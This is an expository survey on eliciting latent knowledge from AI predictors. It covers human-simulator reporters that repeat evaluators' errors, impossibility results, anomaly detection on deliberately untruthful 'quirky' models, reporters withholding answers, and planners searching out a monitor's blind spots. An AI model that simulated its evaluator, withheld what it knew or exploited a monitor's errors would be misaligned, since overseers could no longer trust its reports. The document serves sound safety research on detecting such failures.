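The agreement rule, like enumeration in KWIK learning, can give a wrong answer if the class lacks the direct translator, because several human simulators can agree on a false answer.

Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could find. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss an attack that uses number 9. If the class contains simulators of several observers, and one observer checks number 9, the simulators disagree and the rule abstains. But a more capable system might exploit a fact about transistors that no person knows. Every simulated observer then concludes that the diamond is there, and the rule answers "yes".

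A developer who trains many reporters and requires them to agree runs the same risk. The Alignment Research Center, which considered this idea among the 197 proposals to its ELK contest, replied that agreement can help only if the reporters already include direct translators, and that getting even one would achieve most of the benefit. It added that if training favours particular human simulators, selecting for agreement will tend to favour them too.

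How much this matters depends on how the developer uses agreement. If an ensemble has nine human simulators and one direct translator, keeping only the reporters that match the majority removes the translator. If the developer requires unanimity instead, the translator's answer blocks every false "yes" about a hidden theft that the predictor represents internally. Neither method helps if the ensemble has no translator. If each training run had an independent 10 per cent chance of producing one, ten runs would include at least one translator 65 per cent of the time. With a 1 per cent chance per run, the figure falls to 10 per cent. Runs that share data and a training method aren't independent, so even a large ensemble may contain only human simulators.

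Some methods search for different rules deliberately. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) uses unlabelled data from the new setting to train a small set of diverse classifiers. Its tests include bird photographs in which a classifier can label every training example correctly from the background alone. *ACE and Diverse Generalization* (2025) also rewards confident disagreement between rules, but only on selected inputs, to avoid artificial differences. It performed strongly at detecting measurement tampering, a problem similar to the one in the vault. Searching this way makes an ensemble more likely to contain a direct translator, but only if the training process can produce one.

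### Abstentions without a teacher

For a class containing only the two reporters, the KWIK bound is one abstention, because a single reliable inspection of a hidden theft eliminates the human simulator. If nobody can do that inspection, the version space never shrinks. If 50 of each day's 1,000 plans contain a hidden theft, the reporter abstains 50 times a day for as long as it runs. Adding its own answers to the easy set, as in the iteration argument, doesn't help, because both reporters in the class already give those answers.

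Christiano and colleagues considered better teachers. A trusted person could plan the tampering, perhaps using vulnerability 9, and then label footage that would fool an observer. This rules out a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that checks all 100 vulnerabilities and draws the best conclusion a person could reach. AI assistants could help people discover new kinds of attack, but a reporter that simulates people with such assistants would still fit all the labels. The predictor might also learn facts from its training data with fewer resources than people and their assistants would need to discover them. Some attacks would then remain unknown to any teacher the developer could provide.

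*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it the quality each time, and then asking for the answer an ideal evaluator would give. The Alignment Research Center had examined a similar idea in its contest, where the developer trains the model with evaluators numbered from 1 to N and then asks it about a much higher number. It warned that the model might learn how the training data arose for each number, and then behave badly for a number the real process could never produce. The developer could not detect this fault by testing the model against existing evaluators.

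### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues formalize this difficulty. In their model, an agent receives observations and a question about a variable Y that the developers cannot see. The agent gives an answer D, an evaluator gives a verdict E, and the agent earns 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. For example, an agent might learn to judge code from an engineer's verdicts and later face code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

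Let S be the set of distributions available for training. The theorem states that a training strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent if three conditions hold:

- The reward follows the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes on S, but makes some on at least one distribution outside S.
- The strategy is indifferent between the agents that perform optimally on S. In other words, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

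The proof has four steps:

1. Define two goals. One rewards the agent for giving the most probable value of Y, and the other rewards it for matching E.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes on S, so the same answers are optimal for both goals there.
3. Consider an agent that tries to match E under every distribution. It performs optimally on S, so the strategy may produce it.
4. On a distribution where the evaluator makes mistakes, this agent repeats them, while an honest agent would give the most probable value of Y.

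The model also assumes that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, that the agent is never mistaken about its own observations, and that the evaluator has a correct model of the world. Friedl and colleagues call the last assumption overly optimistic. These assumptions mostly make the developers' task easier, so dropping them is unlikely to make behaviour-based training work.

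The condition of indifference is the most restrictive. It assumes that the developers cannot rule out any agent that performs optimally in training, and the proof shows that the simulator is one of these agents. The paper's abstract states more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But the theorem would not apply to a training algorithm known to favour honest agents, because that algorithm would not be indifferent.

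### Whether abstaining escapes the theorem

Every answer in Friedl and colleagues' framework gives a value of Y, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover a reporter that can answer "I don't know".

A small change to the proof covers rewards for abstaining. Suppose an abstention earns 0.9, so the best policy is to answer only when at least 90 per cent sure of earning the full reward. An honest agent applies this threshold to its probability for the truth, and a simulator applies it to its probability for the evaluator's verdict. If the verdict matches the truth in every training case, these probabilities are equal in training, and both agents abstain on the same cases. On a well-hidden theft, the simulator is almost certain that the evaluator will say "yes", so it answers "yes". Rewarding abstention therefore doesn't rule out the simulator. This argument assumes slightly more than the original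 proof, which requires only that the most probable verdict match the most probable truth.

An agent that can abstain could copy the honest agent on the training distributions and abstain everywhere else. This agent would also perform optimally in training. A developer can select it deliberately, for example with a strategy that abstains whenever the optimal candidates disagree. Such a strategy is no longer indifferent, so the theorem does not apply to it. The resulting agent never gives a false answer about a hidden theft, but it also never answers the questions that reporters were meant for. It would not count as a solution for Friedl and colleagues, who require answers to questions about variables hidden from the developers.

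### Preferring simple or fast reporters

To get true answers about hidden thefts, the developer needs a reason other than its behaviour in training to favour the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues examined several penalties that might provide one.

A penalty on complexity might favor a direct translator over a human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the translator only needs to locate each human concept in the predictor. But as the predictor grows, translation may become more complicated while the human model stays the same size. If the predictor tracks atoms or fields, even counting the people in a room could take a long program.

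A penalty on computing time might work because the simulator must run the human model to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse the predictor's computation. But here too, a large enough predictor could make translation slower. Christiano and colleagues found this approach more promising than the others because they could not rule out a training set with problems hard enough to keep the translator faster.

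Another proposal penalizes the reporter for using late stages of the predictor's computation. This is meant to favor the translator, which can stop once the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, over the simulator, which seems to need the finished video. The penalty fails if a robber hacks the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the hack succeeds, it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but the theft itself is still undecided. A reporter that answers as soon as it can predict human belief therefore finishes before the translator.

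Simplicity is more useful for choosing one reporter than for deciding when to abstain. Suppose the translator takes 10,000 bits to specify and the shortest simulator 50,000. A class limited to 20,000 bits excludes the simulator but still has room for the translator with an added exception, such as reversing the answer for plans with more than 20 commands. The agreement rule would therefore abstain on all those plans. The developer could instead use the simplest rule that fits the labels, which here would be the translator. If the sizes were swapped, the same procedure would select the simulator, and both reporters would still have perfect scores on the easy set.

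### Abstaining when the reason is unusual

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests examining why the predictor expects to see a diamond. Used as a rule for abstaining, the method works as follows:

1. Collect cases where the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is really there.
2. Find an explanation, based on the predictor's weights and these inputs, of why it forecasts images of a diamond.
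3. For a new plan whose predicted footage shows the diamond, test whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast.
4. Answer "yes" if it does, and abstain if it does not.

Suppose the normal explanation is that the camera records light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. A robber then replaces the diamond with a fake between two video frames. The picture does not change, but the arrangement of atoms does, so the explanation fails and the reporter abstains.

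Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside the predictor, whereas the methods that abstain on unfamiliar inputs look for unusual plans. A plan can look ordinary and still hack the camera, or look strange and leave the diamond untouched. Mechanistic anomaly detection needs no labelled examples of hidden theft, and it could work even if nobody found the direct translator.

The main obstacle is that nobody has a precise definition of "explanation" that is known to work. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged this in its proposal and thought it quite possible that finding explanations for large models would be infeasible. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on the same approach, describes how an algorithm might use an explanation. The explanation would identify simple features of the model's internal activity, such as the product of three activations, that account for its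 good performance in training. If the same features cannot predict good performance on a new input, the algorithm flags it.

The explanation also has to be specific enough. "The predictor forecasts what the camera will record" explains the normal cases, but it also explains hacked cameras, so a reporter that used it would never abstain on tampering. With a very specific explanation, the reporter may abstain even though the diamond is safe, for example when a robber brings a new type of drill and the vault stops it in a new way.

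One proposed way to tell these cases apart assumes that tampering is fragile. If a plan hacks two cameras and a developer deletes half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty pedestal. Deleting half of an honest plan might let the thief succeed, but both cameras would usually show that the diamond was gone. However, a plan with 100 actions has about 10^30 subsets, so the developer would need an efficient way to search them. The test can also reject an honest plan that protects the cameras from a thief's tampering, because deleting half of its actions leaves some cameras unprotected.

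### Experiments on deliberately untruthful models

Researchers can test these ideas on models trained to give wrong answers in known circumstances. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes 96 such models, trained on 12 sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and, if it contained "Bob", to make a systematic error, such as accepting a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

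To detect untruthful behaviour, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on Alice's easy questions. They recorded the typical pattern of the probes' outputs across the model's layers and gave each new case an anomaly score based on its distance from that pattern. They used no "Bob" prompts to build the detector, but it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. This means that a random case from Bob had a 95% chance of getting a higher anomaly score than a random case from Alice, compared with 50% for guessing.

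The 2023 result showed that a model's internal activity can reveal untruthful behaviour without examples of it, but the test was easier than it looked because all of the normal cases contained the name "Alice". A detector could succeed by detecting that the name was missing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used 16 names for each role and tested the detectors on unseen names. This usually made detection harder, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. The table shows some of the paper's results for tasks on which both models had learned the two behaviours.

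| Task | Mistral 7B, average detector | Mistral 7B, best detector | Llama 3.1 8B, average detector | Llama 3.1 8B, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The columns for the best detector are optimistic, because choosing it required knowing which cases were anomalous. Among detectors that had access only to trusted cases, the best average across tasks was about 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. Detectors that could also use unlabelled test cases reached 0.94 and 0.79. Llama was the more capable model, but two models are too few to show that capability makes detection harder.

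A detector with a high AUROC can still require many abstentions. Suppose the anomaly scores of truthful and untruthful answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the owner wants the reporter to abstain on 99 per cent of the untruthful answers. With an AUROC of 0.95, the reporter must also abstain on half of the truthful ones. That share rises to 81 per cent at an AUROC of 0.85 and 91 per cent at 0.76. Real scores may have other shapes, but with detectors of this quality, a reporter cannot strictly limit false answers without losing much of its coverage.

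Combining detectors might help, and *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) recommends it for developers who want to be especially cautious. But Johnston and colleagues found that most detectors based on internal activity succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some pairs. Another kind of detector, which measured how much changing parts of the model would affect its answer, gave a more independent signal, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve performance.

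A probe can also be trained to recover the true answer instead of only raising an alarm. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on questions where the right answer was also the answer the model would give, so a probe, like a reporter, could learn either to find the truth or to predict the output. On Bob's hard questions, the best type of probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.79. The baseline that followed Bob's errors scored 0.53, and a probe trained on the right answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87, so the best type recovered about 75 per cent of the difference between them. Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while some on later layers followed the model's false output.

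A reporter could use such a probe to abstain whenever the probe and the model's answer disagree. Mallen and colleagues note that a method can be useful even if it is no more accurate than other sources, as long as it makes different mistakes. But their models had learned the correct answers to hard questions during fine-tuning, under Alice's name, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe would find knowledge for which nobody had supplied labels. Probes are also sensitive to new kinds of question, which is another reason for caution.

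Newer work uses a wider range of methods. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) trains a model to hint at a secret word without stating it, then recovers the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model, with direct access to the model's internal states, to reveal what the model knows. *MechELK* (2026) tests its method on quirky models and counts missed cases of hidden knowledge separately from false alarms. Separate counts are more useful than an AUROC to an owner choosing an abstention threshold.

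All these tests use knowledge that researchers can check, which may make the problem easier. The Alignment Research Center suggested experiments in small simulated worlds with a diamond, cameras and a robber, but noted that the direct translator is probably no harder to learn than the human simulator in worlds this simple. A method could therefore succeed there and still fail on a predictor for which the human simulator is easier to learn.

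Setting the abstention threshold is a related problem. Mallen and colleagues point out that a detector trained on easy truthful cases may treat hard truthful cases as anomalies. In an experiment, researchers can adjust the threshold because they know which answers are false. The vault's owner can count the reporter's abstentions but not the hidden thefts it fails to flag.

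## Testing a reporter before relying on it

An acceptance test can measure a reporter only on questions whose answers someone knows, such as questions about thefts that engineers staged. The owner can still learn a good deal from the test, provided it separates different kinds of question.

### An acceptance test in five steps

1. Fix the distribution of questions. If a planner (a program that searches for plans) will submit plans to the reporter, the test plans should come from that planner.
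2. Divide the questions into kinds before seeing any of the reporter's answers.
3. Set an error limit and a coverage floor for each kind.
4. Freeze the reporter and its threshold, then run it once on held-out questions with known answers.
5. Decide what will happen after an abstention on each kind. The owner might discard the plan, send an inspector or wait for more sensor data.

Suppose the vault's owner requires an error rate of at most 1 per cent and coverage of at least 30 per cent on every kind, and tests the reporter on 10,000 questions.

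| Kind of plan | Questions | Answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Upper limit on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5,000 | 4,800 | 96% | 2 | 0.2% |
| Complicated | 3,000 | 2,550 | 85% | 5 | 0.5% |
| Sensor fault | 1,000 | 630 | 63% | 0 | 0.7% |
| Suspected tampering | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 0 | 19.7% |
| All | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80% | 7 | 0.2% |

The limits for the four kinds hold jointly with 95 per cent confidence, and the limit in the last row holds with 95 per cent confidence on its own. The reporter is excellent by the last row's figures, but it fails both requirements on suspected tampering. It made no errors there, but 20 answers are too few to support a 1 per cent limit. Supporting that limit would take at least 436 error-free answers, or about 21,800 questions at 2 per cent coverage. The owner can still accept the reporter for the other three kinds and send every case of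 suspected tampering to an inspector.

The "suspected tampering" kind contains only plans that look suspicious to someone. A well-hidden theft would count as a simple plan, so engineers need to stage such thefts and list them as a separate kind.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes such a test in medicine. The trial enrolled 900 diabetic patients to evaluate a program that looks for eye disease in photographs. The investigators set minimum values in advance for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the program detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The program reached 87.2 per cent sensitivity against a minimum of 85, and 90.7 per cent specificity against a minimum of 82.5. The investigators also set a target for imageability, roughly the share of patients whose photographs the program could grade, and the result was 96.1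 per cent.

The people taking those photographs had completed standardised training, and coverage can be lower in ordinary use. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes observations of a different program for the same disease in 11 Thai clinics. According to NZ Optics, poor lighting there led to images the program could not grade, and poor network connections delayed screening or forced patients to reschedule. A developer who measures coverage only under good conditions will miss such problems.

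### Gaps between groups

Abstention can help some groups much more than others, even as average accuracy improves. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed this on five datasets of images and text. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, lowering average coverage from 100 to 50 per cent raised accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 per cent in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. On CelebA, where the model identified hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

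They explain this by proving that, when confidence over right and wrong answers follows one of a common family of symmetric distributions, a stricter threshold raises accuracy on a group if the model gets more than half of that group right, and lowers it if the model gets less than half right. A human simulator on well-hidden thefts is an extreme example of a model that gets less than half right, because a stricter threshold removes its few low-confidence answers and keeps its confident errors.

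Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to do well on their worst group, which made accuracy similar across groups before any abstention. Abstaining then helped every group. This training needs group labels, and for a reporter it would need known examples of each kind of tampering.

Coverage can be just as uneven. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested three image models on Waterbirds, a set of photographs of land and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The confidence score was the margin, the difference between the scores of the two most likely answers. With a single threshold set for 80 per cent coverage, the least-answered group's coverage was 13 to 22 percentage points below the average. Changing only the background changed the margin, so the score partly measured whether bird and background matched.

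Using the top answer's score alone narrowed the gap to between 4 and 6 points and raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second dataset, NICO++, the same change raised the worst group's error rate by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and for one model it did no better than adding random noise to the margin. Noise is a useful comparison because it also evens out coverage, by making abstention more random. Sahoo and colleagues report a group's error rate only if the model answered at least 25 of its cases, so the 20 answers on suspected tampering would be too few.

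Other work changes the abstention rule itself. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, predicted from US data whether people had high incomes. When the model used ordinary confidence-based abstention and answered 80 per cent of cases, the share of high earners wrongly classed as low earners differed by 40 percentage points between white men and Black women, a larger gap than without abstention. Their method, which also abstains on confident predictions that look unfair beside those for similar people, halved the gap but lowered accuracy on the answered cases from 83 to 80 per cent.

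The method reverses predictions that look both unfair and uncertain. A reporter should abstain on these instead, because a reversed answer may be false even if it makes the groups more equal.

The choice of groups also matters. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that researchers usually check abstaining models only for broad groups, so they don't examine differences between smaller subgroups. In the vault, a reporter could have good coverage of fake diamonds and none of hacked cameras, and a test that grouped both under "suspected tampering" would miss the difference.

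### Inability and withheld answers

A reporter may have low coverage on one kind of question because it lacks the answers, or because it abstains even though it would answer correctly under other conditions. Such abstention need not be strategic, since the training methods that rewarded abstention too heavily produced it. Three tests help distinguish these causes. The table lists the expected results of each, not experimental results.

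| Test | Answer missing | Answer withheld | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat questions the reporter once answered correctly | Abstains only where earlier answers were lucky guesses | Abstains on answers it gave reliably | Retraining erased the knowledge |
| Rephrase the question | Abstains on every wording | Answers some wordings correctly | It is sensitive to wording on all topics |
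| Reward answering, or remove the option to abstain | Does about as well as guessing | Does much better than guessing | It has weak evidence, below the required confidence |

For the first test, the developer should keep a private set of questions and mix them into later tests. Each should be a question the reporter has already answered correctly many times in a row, because one correct answer to a yes-or-no question shows little.

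A rephrasing test needs a baseline, such as how often the reporter switches between answering and abstaining when questions about simple plans are reworded. If it switches on 5 per cent of those questions but on 40 per cent of reworded questions about tampering, general sensitivity to wording would not explain the difference. Asking both "Is the diamond in the vault?" and "Has the diamond left the vault?" also catches a reporter that has learned to abstain after certain words.

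In the third test, the tester takes 100 questions on which the reporter abstained, half with the answer "yes" and half "no", and makes it answer. A guesser would get 70 or more right about once in 25,000 attempts, so that score is strong evidence of some knowledge. A score of 30 or fewer is equally unlikely from guessing, and suggests that the reporter has the information but avoids giving the right answer. However, the abstentions are unjustified only if the forced answers are accurate enough to meet the owner's standard. If the owner requires 99 per cent confidence, a reporter that is right 70 per cent of the time should abstain. The collapsed models of Che and colleagues were right 94 to 97 per cent of the time when forced to answer, which would meet a 90 per cent standard but not a 99 per cent one.

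Stating a reward in the prompt is a weak incentive, because the models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested barely reacted to stated penalties. Brief training is a stronger incentive. The developer can reward right answers on half of the questions the reporter abstained on, then test it on the other half. A sudden jump in accuracy after a few examples suggests that the reporter already knew the answers, and a slow rise suggests that it is learning them. All of these tests can expose a withheld answer, but none can rule one out, because a reporter that abstains consistently under every condition looks just like one that does not know.

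### Checking that low confidence is real

An organisation could have its own reasons for a model to seem unsure. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, consider a lender that avoids refusing certain applicants openly by labelling them "uncertain" and sending them through a burdensome review. Their check compares the model's stated confidence with its accuracy:

1. An auditor chooses a reference set of cases with known answers.
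2. The model answers them all and gives a confidence score for each.
3. The auditor sorts the answers into bands by confidence and calculates, for each band, the difference between the share of right answers and the average confidence.
4. If any band's difference exceeds a limit set in advance, the model fails.

In one experiment, an image classifier whose confidence on pictures of willows had been artificially lowered still put 92 per cent of them in the right category, and its calibration in the affected confidence band was off by 58 points. Average calibration error can hide a gap like this. In an experiment on loans, the tampering affected 2 per cent of applicants and raised the average error only from 0.9 to 2.9 points, while the error in the affected band was 11 points.

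A cryptographic proof lets the auditor confirm, without seeing the model's weights, that the scores came from the committed model. This took under a second per case for the models of tabular data. It would take an estimated 333 seconds per case for a larger image model, or almost four days for 1,000 cases.

Rabanser and colleagues stress two limits. The reference set must include enough cases of the suspect kind, and a failed check is only a reason to investigate, because models are often miscalibrated by accident. For the vault, the reference set therefore needs staged thefts. The check also requires confidence scores, so it cannot examine a reporter that outputs only "I don't know."

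### When a planner chooses the questions

A reporter can pass all these tests and still be wrong about most of the plans it approves. Suppose it approves every good plan and 1 in 1,000 bad ones. On a test with 5,000 plans of each type, it approves 5 bad plans and 5,000 good ones, so 0.1 per cent of the approved plans are bad. If a planner then tries 10,000 bad plans and 5 good ones, the reporter approves about 10 bad plans and all 5 good ones, so about two thirds of the approved plans are bad.

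In general, with b bad plans, g good plans, a rate f of wrong approvals among bad plans and a rate a of approvals among good ones, the expected numbers give

share of approved plans that are bad = b · f / (b · f + g · a).

If the reporter abstains on 2 of the 5 good plans, the share of approved plans that are bad rises to 77 per cent. For that share to fall to 1 per cent with all 5 good plans approved, the reporter could wrongly approve at most about 1 in 198,000 bad plans. Certifying that rate would require testing the reporter on about 593,000 bad plans without a wrong approval.

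This calculation assumes that the planner's bad plans are no more deceptive than those in the test. A planner that adjusts each plan after a rejection, or prefers the plans with the highest confidence, may find the reporter's errors much faster. If the reporter's answers vary between runs, the planner can also resubmit the same bad plan until it passes.

| Guarantee | After selection by a planner |
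|---|---|
| Every answer is right (the consistent selective strategy) | Holds, though coverage may fall to zero |
| Every answer is right and abstentions are limited (KWIK) | Holds, if a reliable teacher answers after each abstention |
| Few errors in a batch of new cases (Rejectron) | Holds as a share of plans submitted, so most approved plans can still be bad |
| Few mistakes in a stream with injected questions (Goel and colleagues) | Holds against the adversaries the theorem covers, if someone reveals the truth after every question |
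| Selective risk certified on held-out questions | Fails, unless the held-out plans came from the same search |
| Measured coverage, overall or by kind | Fails, unless the test plans came from the same search |

The first four guarantees also require a hypothesis class that contains the true rule, so for large neural networks, developers can obtain only the certificates that selection invalidates.

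A weaker limit still applies if the planner draws N plans from the tested distribution and then picks one. The chance that it picks a wrongly approved plan is at most N times the rate of wrong approvals per plan. If that rate is 1 in 1,000, the limit is 1 per cent when N is 10, but it is useless when N is 10,000. Reducing the number of candidate plans is therefore a way to improve safety.

The owner can also test the reporter and planner together. Engineers freeze both, run the search as in normal use and inspect the plans the reporter approves. In the example, ten of the 15 approved plans are bad. If inspectors can recognise a bad plan, checking five at random has only a 1 in 3,003 chance of missing all ten. A faster planner, or one that runs for longer, needs a new test.

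### When people receive the abstentions

The fifth step of the acceptance test needs a staffing estimate. Suppose inspectors can check 300 plans a day. If the reporter abstains on 200 of the 1,000 plans it receives each day, they can check all 200 with time to spare. If suspected tampering rises to half of all plans, coverage falls to 45 per cent and the reporter abstains on about 550. The queue then grows by 250 plans a day and after four days holds more than three days' work. Abstentions tend to cluster like this because one cause affects many cases at once.

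Robotaxis in San Francisco showed what can happen when many requests for human help arrive at once. When a traffic light is dark, a Waymo vehicle treats the junction as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a person to confirm its choice. In December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog that delayed responses. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 vehicles stalled, that people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times, and that stalled vehicles delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo declined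 to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each vehicle.

Waymo has since given its vehicles information about power cuts so that they can drive "more decisively". Fewer requests are justified if this information makes the vehicles' own choices more reliable. Only lowering the threshold would have reduced delays but increased errors. An owner who makes a similar change to a reporter should measure selective risk again to check whether the reporter has become more reliable or is only abstaining less.

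People may also handle the abstained cases badly. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examine credit decisions and predictions of reoffending, and point out that the human reviewer can't observe the future outcome any more than the model can. Abstention also sends applicants from groups with little training data to manual review more often, which is slower and can give results that depend on the individual loan officer. Sargeant and colleagues argue that UK equality law favours showing the prediction with a warning flag, though they are unsure whether this improves decisions. A reporter could also give flagged guesses, but the test would then have to include them in selective risk.

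Heavy workloads and missing answers both create pressure to lower the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows the effect of a lower threshold in software used by British police forces. The software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database and returns only candidates above a similarity threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, it found 91.9 per cent of true matches and returned no false ones. At 0.8, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false candidate for 0.04 per cent of white subjects, 4.0 per cent of Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent of Black subjects. The 0.9 threshold removed this disparity, but the share of true matches it found still ranged from 98 per cent for Asian subjects to 87 per cent for Black subjects.

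Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. These figures do not separate lost true matches from avoided false ones, so they do not show whether the higher threshold was worse for investigations. The Home Office responds in its *Summary* (2025) that a trained user and an investigator examine every match, and that it has bought a replacement algorithm. Human review may catch many of the false matches, but it adds to the reviewers' work.

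The vault's owner can prepare for the same pressure by agreeing on coverage floors and inspectors' hours before the test, including for days when abstentions surge. Anyone who later wants to lower the threshold should have to repeat the acceptance test at the new setting.
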